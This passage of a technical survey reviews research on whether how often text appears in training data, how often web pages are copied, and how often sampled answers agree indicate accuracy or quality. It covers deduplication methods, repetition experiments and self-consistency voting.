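One early study dealt with that objection by retraining a model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

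The researchers then chose questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents from another corpus and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, it did much worse on questions for which many documents had been deleted and only slightly worse on those for which few had. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder. This is strong evidence that models know some facts because those facts appear often in the training data.

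The counts were rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of the information needed. The rest only mentioned the two names.

Recent work confirms the pattern in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked 8,913 references against online catalogues. They summarise the results with the formula

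quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

Quality measures how accurate the references are on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Across 16 models of known size, the formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. In a straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in three of the four model families.

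S comes from a catalogue of publications, so it is only a stand-in for the number of times a topic appears in the training data. The score depends only on whether the cited work exists and the reference gives its title, authors and date correctly, so an accurate reference to a badly flawed paper gets full marks.

Researchers are still working out exactly what to count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often text refers to a person or thing from how often it uses a particular name for it. Both correlate with higher accuracy, but for standard names, the number of references to the person or thing is the stronger predictor. Frequency also doesn't fully predict what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what models knew at successive points in training and found that they forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and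 learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

None of these studies tests whether the more common of two competing claims is the true one. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, came closer by hand-checking 700 sentences from models' answers. Sentences were correct 24% of the time when their subject and object never occurred near each other in the reference corpus, and 81% of the time when they did so at least 20 times.

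A count of zero is a useful sign that a sentence may be wrong, but about one in five sentences with a high count is also wrong. The method ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Dante was born in Florence" gets the same count as "Dante died in Florence". For their training experiments, Fan and colleagues counted occurrences in Wikipedia, where editors have already removed many false claims. Counts from unfiltered web pages might be less reliable.

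The counts served only as a small extra reward. A sentence with no matches lost 0.2 points and one with 20 or more gained 0.1, while a separate reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. All six models trained this way became more accurate on all five main tests of factual knowledge. Because the models also received a reward for correct answers, their improvement over the untrained models doesn't show how much the counts contributed.

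### Common misconceptions

If models repeat what is common, they should do badly on questions where a popular belief is false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were usually the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave an irrelevant description of mirrors, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

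Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions and were not merely confused by the style of the questions. But Lin and colleagues inferred, without counting, that the false answers were common in the training text. They had also tried 437 of the questions on GPT-3, keeping only those it sometimes failed to answer correctly. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would be wrong on ordinary questions, and the same filter may explain part of GPT-3's poor showing against other models.

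Later results have not consistently shown the link between size and misconceptions. Fan and colleagues tested four small models from 2024 and 2025 on TruthfulQA with a different scoring method. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 46%, while a Llama model with 3 billion scored 36%. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 43%, slightly below the 45% for the 4-billion version. All four are post-trained models, whereas the original GPT-3 mostly imitated web text, so the newer results reflect both what was common in pretraining and what the developers rewarded later.

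Repetition in the prompt can also sway a trained model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting claims from different kinds of source. The models tended to prefer claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference, even though the repetition added no evidence that the claim was true.

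### When every answer is equally good

Many requests have no correct answer, and a model's most common response to them may differ from the most common one in its training text. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used such requests to test how far word frequency explains models' choices. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word replies and repeated each prompt eight times. The first runs took place in July 2026 and the rest in September and October.

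The models often gave the same answer. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of those for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the replies.

Parikh then ranked the answers in each category by how often they occur in a large collection of text. The models' most frequent answer was also the most common word in the text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers and potato less than 1%, although "potato" is about three times as common in writing. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. More common words did tend to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 within categories. But the models' top answers received 63% of the answers on average, compared with the 12%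 they would have received if the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency.

This shows that general word frequency does not determine the choice. It is weaker evidence about frequency in the relevant context, which matters because training pushes a model to match what followed a particular prompt. "Potato" may be common in recipes while "carrot" is more common in lists of example vegetables, and Parikh's counts don't separate these uses. The counts also come from a general collection of texts, not from the models' own training data.

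Parikh used public checkpoints from several points in the training of a few open models to see when the uniformity appeared. The models moved most towards the shared answers during supervised fine-tuning, when they are trained on examples of good responses, and later stages changed little. Whatever the cause, the agreement of 105 models is no evidence of quality here, because "oak" is no better an answer than "elm".

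### Tracing a story pattern to its training data

The same tendency appears in fiction, and one study traced it in the training data of a fully open model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models from different developers five simple prompts for a story, running each prompt 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and more than half had a lighthouse.

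These words were far less common in every source examined. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It occurred 4.0 times per million in web fiction from the pretraining data of Olmo 3, the open model among the four, and 52.7 times per million in Olmo's post-training stories. Just under 4% of those post-training stories (3,053 of 78,958) contained at least one of the 11 words.

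These stories made up a larger share of the later training stages. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used to train the model on preferences between pairs of responses, and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair, so the 8.0% figure doesn't show whether the preference stage favoured lighthouse stories. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained the words, the preference stage did not favour them, and the pairs simply included more of them than the fine-tuning data did.

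The number of relevant stories may also be much smaller than 78,958. Many of the stories in the post-training data are fan fiction about existing characters, which a bare request for a story does not call for. If lighthouse stories were common among the few examples that answered an open-ended request, the model could have been matching frequencies after all. Hamilton and Mimno speculate instead that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave these stories as a safe choice. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

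Finding 3,053 stories that contain the pattern does not prove that they caused it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates the result by calling it an attribution of the pattern to its source documents. To establish the cause, researchers would have to remove those stories and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for facts. Removing the stories might not restore variety, either. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models overused other names instead.

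## Measurements of web text: are often-copied pages better pages?

Nijkamp and colleagues treat the number of copies of a web page as one sign of its quality, whereas most developers have seen copies mainly as waste to remove before training. Both practices depend on software that can find the copies.

Most of the web text in open training sets comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. A page that stays online may appear in dozens of snapshots, often with small changes such as a new date, so a search for identical text misses many copies. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on a 70-billion-parameter model with openly published training data, describes a collection that still held 40 billion documents after the team had removed exact copies. Comparing every document with every other is impossible at this scale, because there are about 8 × 10²⁰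 pairs.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

The usual solution is MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers and looks for matches between the lists. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it to build FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Their software works in four steps:

1. It splits each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs found in either. A 100-word page has 96 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 91 runs out of 101, and s is 90%.
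2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software records the smallest number for each page, then repeats this with other hash functions until it has 112 numbers per page.
3. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.
4. It joins matching pages into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The software keeps one page from each cluster at random and deletes the rest.

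The method works because the smallest number across two pages is equally likely to come from any of their runs. The two pages record the same smallest number only if it comes from a run they share, which happens with probability s. All eight numbers in a bucket agree with probability s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 buckets is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability that MinHash matches two pages is over 99.9% if they are 90% similar, 77% if they are 75% similar and 5% if they are 50% similar, so it misses some copies. For example, three widely spaced changes to a 100-word page reduce its similarity to the original to 73%, and MinHash then misses the match about 31% of the time.

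The number of copies also depends on the settings. The K2 Team used runs of 13 words, so changing one word in the same short page reduces s to 74%. A page with ten copies in one dataset might have six or fifteen in another.

### Why developers remove copies, and a case where it backfired

Developers had several reasons to keep only one page from each cluster. A model trained on many copies of a page is more likely to memorise it word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. Copies of test questions in the training data can inflate a model's scores. Repeated text also takes up training time that could be used for new text. By the early 2020s, experiments had linked deduplication to better models, and the practice became routine.

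For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together. They started with the newest and worked backwards, deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. But a model trained on a sample of these tokens did little better than one trained on text that still had its duplicates, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an existing web dataset.

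To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and trained two models, one on the 10% of the text they had kept and one on the 90% they had deleted. They first removed duplicates within the deleted part. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When the researchers looked through the pages, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting in the text they had kept.

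This is partly because a page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot contained a close match, so the surviving pages were mostly ones that had since disappeared or changed too much to match. The deleted pages had later copies, often because they were still online. The comparison therefore shows that pages with later copies were better than pages without them, at least in that snapshot.

Deduplication also changes the proportions of good and bad text. Suppose ten good pages appear in ten snapshots each, and a hundred junk pages appear in one snapshot each. Half of the 200 stored copies are good. Global deduplication keeps one copy of each page, so ten of the remaining 110 are good, or about 9%.

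Penedo and colleagues instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page could appear once in every snapshot. This kept 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched the one trained on RefinedWeb. They suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters with fewer than about a hundred can do harm. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test clusters of different sizes separately.

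### Quality by number of copies

A year later, much of the same team made that comparison in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. This time they removed duplicates before applying their quality filters, and recorded how many pages had been in each cluster of duplicates. The filters are simple rules that reject a page if, for example, it contains too much repetition, has unusually long or short words, or has too few lines ending in punctuation. The team could then calculate the percentage of pages that the filters rejected at each cluster size.

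For French, the graph of these percentages is U-shaped. The filters rejected an above-average share of the pages with no copies and of the most heavily copied pages, and a smaller share of the pages in between. The graphs for most of the other languages the team checked had the same shape, although the lowest point moved with the size of the collection.

A crude rule can reject a good page, such as a poem without punctuation, so a high rejection rate does not prove that pages are poor. The team also had better evidence from training separate models on pages from different ranges of cluster size, in the nine languages they used for testing. They report that the results closely matched the rejection rates, which makes it more likely that the U reflects how useful the pages are for training and not only what the rules penalise.

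### Two ways to turn copies into weights

Deduplication lets developers choose how often a model sees each page. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues based this choice on the rejection rates. Pages in the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in the training data. Pages in any cluster size with an above-average rejection rate appear once. The remaining sizes get weights in between. If g is the overall rejection rate, r the rate for a given cluster size and r_min the lowest rate for any size, a straight-line version of this rule is

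weight = 1 + 9(g − r) / (g − r_min)

If the filters reject 50% of all pages and 30% of pages at the best cluster size, pages from a cluster size with a 40% rejection rate would appear 5.5 times on average.

LLM360's *TxT360* is a dataset built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 other sources. Its developers used fixed weights that rise with the number of copies. They repeated a page three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had 6 to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000 and ten times if it had more. The K2 Team used the same weights to train K2-V2.

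Penedo and colleagues object that fixed weights don't transfer well between languages, because smaller collections have smaller clusters. They also found that the most heavily copied pages, which get the highest weight, are generally worse. *K2-V2* concedes that the number of copies is only an indirect sign of quality and that the K2 Team chose the weights by judgement, with some guidance from small experiments. The team also found that clusters of 1,000 or more pages usually contain standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

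The K2 data can also be used to check whether quality rises with the number of copies. The team ran a stricter filter over the deduplicated web pages and set aside the highest-scoring 22%. The filter scores a page's text and layout, not how many copies it has. The table shows how much of the training data came from each group of English web pages, and how much of that text passed the stricter filter.

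| Copies found | Times repeated | Share of all training data | Part from the stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% | 29% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 18.7% | 50% |
| 6–10 | 5 | 8.1% | 63% |
| 11–100 | 5 | 10.3% | 66% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.3% | 69% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.007% | 58% |

Text from pages with some copies was much more likely to be in the stricter selection than text from pages with none. The team may have repeated the selected pages more often than the others, so the percentages in the last column can't be read as pass rates. But if it did so equally in every row, the order of the rows would be the same. The figures are consistent with FineWeb2's on unique pages, and the percentage falls only above 1,000 copies. The dispute over heavily copied pages matters little in practice for K2-V2, because pages with more than 100 copies make up about 0.3% of its training data.

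In both sets of weights, a page's weight depends on the quality of pages with a similar number of copies. An excellent essay that nobody copied gets a weight of one, because most pages without copies are poor. In FineWeb2, weighting generally improved models, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. But the comparison was with unweighted text, so it does not show that using copy counts works better than scoring each page individually.

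### Better pages or more repetition?

A high copy count may indicate that a page is good, but it also means that the model trains on the same page repeatedly. Experiments in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to separate the effect of quality from the effect of repetition.

They started with DCLM-baseline, a filtered web dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many duplicates. They drew several training sets from it in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each. The first score below is an average over 22 tasks. The second is for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, on which guessing would score 25.

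| How they chose the text | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped whole groups of duplicates | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed duplicates, then sampled at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled at random from the original dataset | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each page with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of the pages ranked best by copy count and classifier | 46.1 | 46.0 |

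The uniform sample, drawn at random from the original dataset, contains about 3.6% of the text. A page that occurs ten times in the dataset has a 31% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 3.6% for a page that occurs only once, but its chance of appearing more than once is only about 5%. The sample is therefore more likely to include often-copied pages, but it doesn't repeat them much.

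Keeping whole groups of duplicates also favours often-copied pages, but it includes every copy. The model trained on this data scored 10.3 points lower on the 22 tasks than the one trained on the uniform sample. Both sets favour the same kind of page, so most of this gap is probably due to repetition.

The uniform sample and the sample drawn after deduplication both repeat few pages, but only the uniform sample favours pages with more copies, so comparing them tests whether copied pages are better. The model trained on the uniform sample scored 2.7 points higher on the 22 tasks and 13.7 points higher on MMLU, so copy count was a sign of quality in this dataset.

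The size of the advantage is uncertain. With a different deduplication program, the gap on the 22 tasks was only 0.8 points. In a test with 12-billion-parameter models, the original dataset beat a deduplicated version by 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and 1.5 on MMLU. The large MMLU gap between the smaller models may be partly because one of them had barely begun to score better than guessing.

Selecting only pages with at least seven duplicates discarded over 96% of the documents. The resulting set still beat the uniform sample on the 22 tasks, but it scored 2.2 points lower on MMLU. For the best set, Fang and colleagues ranked every page by copy count and by the score of a classifier, a small program trained to rate pages for quality. They then used the worse of each page's two ranks, so a page had to do well on both. The comparison didn't include a set chosen by the classifier alone, so the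 best set's score of 46.1 doesn't show how much the copy count contributed.

They also tried repeating the best-ranked pages four times each, which left room for fewer different pages. The scores fell to 44.6 and 38.5. Even when copy count helps to find good pages, a model shouldn't necessarily be trained on them more often.

Repetition makes more sense when good text is scarce. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes through DCLM-baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb as selected by the classifier, could produce a better model than one pass through all of RefinedWeb. They had to strengthen weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Even then, the model trained on ten passes scored 52.3 on the 22 tasks, compared with 55.0 for a model trained on the same amount of DCLM-baseline text without repetition.

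### The cost of exact repetition

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition alone. They chose the pages to repeat at random, so these were no better or worse than the rest. In every run, 90% of the training tokens came from pages that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated pages. Within that 10%, they could repeat a large pool a few times or a small pool thousands of times.

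Intermediate amounts of repetition did the most damage. A model with 34 million parameters did worst with about 1,400 repeats of about 50,000 tokens, and one with 344 million parameters did worst with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. At the worst point, the models' loss on new text was typically about 3% higher than without repetition.

That sounds small, but near the end of training even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of computation. To express the damage in those terms, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the models trained without repetition:

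L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

A model trained without repeated text would need only 67% as much computation to reach the same loss as the largest model trained with it. Repeating a tenth of the text in the most harmful way therefore wasted about a third of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a curve based on only six models.

"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" suggests that a model with limited capacity gives up some ability to handle new text to fit the repeated text. A simple regression model with duplicated data points behaved the same way. On this account, a large pool of text repeated a few times would do less harm because it is hard to memorise, as would a tiny pool because memorising all of it takes up little capacity.

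The weights of up to ten in FineWeb2 and TxT360 are far below the worst numbers of repeats in these experiments. But the worst number fell almost proportionally as models grew, and nobody can safely extend that trend to large models. At the 70 billion parameters of K2-V2, the fitted formula gives a worst number below one, which is meaningless. Earlier work that Chudnovsky and colleagues summarise found that repeating a whole dataset up to about four times does very little harm.

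### Filters that already favour copied pages

The evidence that copied pages are better comes mostly from text that developers had already filtered. FineWeb's developers removed adult sites and pages that failed basic quality rules before deduplicating the dataset. DCLM-baseline contains only the pages that its classifier scored highest. Fang and colleagues found a higher proportion of duplicates in DCLM-baseline than in the larger dataset it came from, so the filter kept copied pages at a higher rate than other pages.

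A filter like this could make copy count look like a sign of quality even if it was not one before. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pages are useful, whether or not anyone has copied them. The filter passes 90% of the useful copied pages, perhaps because they resemble the popular text it was trained on, but only half of the useful unique pages. It also passes 10% of the useless pages in each group. Out of 100 copied pages, 18 useful and 8 useless ones pass, compared with 10 useful and 8 useless ones out of 100 unique pages. In the filtered data, 69% of copied pages are therefore useful, but only 56% of unique ones.

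The rejection rates in FineWeb2 are less open to this objection, because its developers calculated them before the quality filters had removed anything. But the rates still depend on the filters' criteria, so a filter biased towards familiar kinds of page would reject those pages less often.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another indication from a 2-trillion-token English dataset. The team used a small model to score pages for knowledge, educational value, practical help and reasoning. When they removed near-duplicates, the document count fell by 66% and the average combined score fell from 0.313 to 0.300, which implies that the deleted pages averaged about 0.320, slightly more than those that remained. This is weak evidence that the copied pages were better, because the same score had fallen much further, from 0.380 to 0.313, when the team removed badly written pages.

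A stronger test would take a random sample of unfiltered pages, have people judge their quality without knowing how many copies each had, and compare the judgements with the copy counts. Training results would still matter, since a page that people like may not be the most useful for training a model.

### Copies that people make and copies that crawlers make

The TxT360 data records how many copies a document has and how many snapshots they came from, which helps separate reposts by readers from repeated saves by a crawler. LLM360's sample record is a blog post about LG televisions with 166 copies from 57 snapshots. Many of those copies may come from the crawler revisiting the same few addresses.

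After deduplicating each FineWeb snapshot separately, Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one page per web address. This removed 71.5% of the tokens, which means that most of the text came from addresses the crawler had saved more than once. Models trained on the remaining text did worse than models trained on the text before this step. Pages that stay online for years may be better on average, since somebody has to keep the site running. This selection would be weak, because an owner can also leave a poor page online without looking at it.

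How often an archive saves a page also affects how many copies are counted. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from Portugal's national web archive, which saves some news sites every day but the general Portuguese web only once a quarter. A page that stayed unchanged for a year could have 365 copies in one collection and four in another. Removing near-duplicates within each collection cut the number of documents from 731 million to 148 million. The team then gave more weight to larger clusters of near-duplicates, with a cap for very large ones, which they associate with spam and standard text. Unless such weights are adjusted for the archive's schedule, they will be higher for pages it saves more often.

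Nijkamp and colleagues separate how long a page has lasted from how widely it has spread. They measure the first by the number of snapshots that contain the page, and the second by the number of different websites that carry it. The number of websites is closer to a count of people's decisions to copy the page, although automatic mirrors and templates inflate it too. They also keep several versions of each page, so that if they later train the model on a good page more than once, they can avoid some exact repetition.

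### Repeated passages

Often only part of a page is copied, such as a menu or a copyright notice. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 report from the Chinese company Tencent, measures how often individual lines recur after near-duplicate pages have been removed. Lines that occurred only once made up 54% of the text. Lines with two to four copies made up another 22%, and lines with more than 20 made up 11%. On inspection, the most frequent passages were mainly templates, navigation menus, licence notices and advertisements.

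The Tencent researchers concluded that the number of copies to keep should depend on how common and how long a passage is. For very short passages, the number kept is about

C(1 − 0.03)^(C − 1)

where C is the number of copies found. The rule keeps both copies of a 32-character passage that occurs twice, 12 copies if it occurs 33 times, 5 if it occurs 100 times and 1 if it occurs 200 times. It keeps fewer copies of longer passages, and only one if the passage has 512 characters or more, because long identical passages are more likely to be templates or direct copies.

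The rule was tested by training models with 30 billion parameters on versions of an educational web dataset. The average score on eight tests was 51.9 with no further deduplication, 51.5 after removing near-duplicate pages and 52.1 after also reducing every repeated passage to one copy. With the new rule it was 52.9. A cruder method that deletes repeated passages separately within each part of the dataset scored 52.8. The results suggest that keeping some repeats is better than keeping one copy of each passage, but the differences are small. They also don't show that the common passages were better written or more accurate, since the rule keeps a smaller fraction of a passage's copies the more common it is.

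### Sampling from clusters of similar pages

MinHash misses pages that follow the same template but contain different details. Li and colleagues found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, including salary calculators for different US states and lists of colour codes. To find these groups, they converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pages with similar embeddings.

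This method also makes mistakes. When the researchers had GPT-4o check pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, it judged that 37.5% were not duplicates. Specialist pages can look alike because they use the same technical terms. Li and colleagues therefore delete a page only if it matches several others. Each match adds points, up to eight for the closest, and they delete pages that reach ten. This reduced the error rate for the closest pairs to 28%.

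They then sorted the remaining 6.4 billion pages into about 49,000 clusters by meaning. A page scores higher for diversity if its own cluster is loosely packed and far from the others. The sampling weight combines this with a quality score:

weight = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity

A further step increases the advantage of the highest-scoring pages. This system gives a page less weight if many others resemble it, whereas TxT360 gives a page more weight if it had many copies. The two policies can be compatible because Li and colleagues calculate diversity after removing duplicates, so a widely copied page on a rare subject could score well under both.

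Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% on ten tests after training on CuraWeb, compared with 46.3% for DCLM, the best of four existing datasets. Replacing the weighted sampling with uniform sampling lowered performance, and so did leaving in pages with similar meanings. Since the sampling test removed the quality and diversity scores together, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from spreading the sample across clusters.

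## Sampling experiments: does agreement show that an answer is right?

Repeated sampling shows which answer a model gives most often. To find out how often that answer is right, researchers ask models questions with known answers and compare the most common response to each question with the answer key.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard way to use repeated samples. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A program then samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. It compares only the final answers, so two solutions that both reach 18, for example, agree even if their reasoning differs.

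Early gains from voting in arithmetic were large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a vote among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Newer models start higher and gain less. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compared single answers with votes among ten samples on up to 1,000 questions from each of six tests. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after voting.

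| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 83.2 → 92.2 | 92.8 → 94.5 | 95.9 → 96.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 39.4 → 52.5 | 71.9 → 76.7 | 65.1 → 68.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 62.4 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 56.1 | 85.2 → 86.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8 → 73.6 | 76.7 → 77.2 | 84.1 → 84.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 57.2 → 63.0 | 72.6 → 75.2 | 73.9 → 75.0 |
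| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 74.9 → 79.4 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 84.4 → 84.7 |

Voting helped in all 18 comparisons, even on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular but false beliefs. The largest model gained at most 3.5 points.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

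Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because a question that the model usually gets wrong has little accuracy to lose. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model's most common answer is wrong and it gives the right answer 20% of the time. On a third question, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and every other answer less often. Choosing the most common answer among many samples lowers accuracy to about 0% on the first two questions and raises it to about 100% on the third. Average accuracy rises from 27% to 33%.

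Knowing how many samples were right is not enough to predict the result of a vote. If four samples out of ten are right, the vote succeeds when the six wrong answers all differ and fails when they all match. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows how to calculate upper and lower limits on a vote's accuracy from the number of right samples. If the records also include which samples gave the same answer, the method gives the exact average accuracy over all votes of a chosen size.

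### Accuracy at different levels of agreement

A developer without an answer key can count how many samples agree, and may treat the leading answer's share of the votes as the probability that it is right. That works if the shares are calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example of 20 questions where the votes split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If the shares were perfectly calibrated, the leading answer would be right on 12 of the questions, the second on four, and the other two on two each.

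Accuracy usually rises with agreement, but often falls short of the vote share. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports how often votes were right on questions about sound recordings, and Bahuguna does so for GPQA. The audio study defines its three levels separately, so its column boundaries differ from those of the other rows.

| Questions and models | Low agreement | Medium agreement | High agreement |
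|---|---|---|---|
| Audio questions, several models | 32% | 43% | 67% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| GPQA, Llama-3-8B | 30.4% | 33.3% | 28.6% |

In the GPQA rows, high agreement means that at least 75% of the samples gave the same answer. Qwen was right on only about half of its high-agreement questions. Llama was no more accurate on its high-agreement questions than on the others, but it had only 35 of them, and its accuracy on the whole test was only slightly better than chance.

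Jerge and Evans (2026) found agreement much more informative in *NoisyCoconut*. They produced five lines of reasoning per question by adding random noise to a model's internal state, which differs from ordinary sampling. The answer was typically wrong 40% to 70% of the time when few of the five agreed, but generally less than 15% of the time when all five did. On GSM8K, none of the five models tested exceeded 75% accuracy with a single answer, but all exceeded 90% on the questions where the five answers matched. Those questions made up 31% to 53% of the test.

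*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares two uses of agreement for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. The larger gain comes from leaving out those questions, not from better answers.

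Agreement can also save computation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated stopping as soon as the samples showed a consensus, which cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. The extra samples had mostly confirmed the existing majority answers, whether those were right or wrong.

### Models that agree with themselves too much

Ding also found that the model with the most consistent answers was not the most accurate. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Overall, majority voting was similarly accurate for the two models, at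 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini.

Ding suggested that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to write out its reasoning cut its error rate from 39% to 28% when agreement was high. The answer key may also have been wrong for some questions.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions and again drew 50 samples for each order. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and that answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. The size of the fall is uncertain because the test used only 48 questions, but repeating a multiple-choice question with its options reordered is an easy way to check for an effect that ordinary resampling doesn't detect.

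More accurate models can still repeat their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and on versions of each question that were reworded, translated or given distracting text. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

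The 60% is the share of errors that were consistent, not the share of consistent answers that were wrong. If the models got 10 out of 100 questions wrong, six of those errors would be consistent. If nearly all 90 right answers were consistent too, a consistent answer would be right about 94% of the time. Agreement would then be good evidence on average, but checking for it would miss most of the errors.

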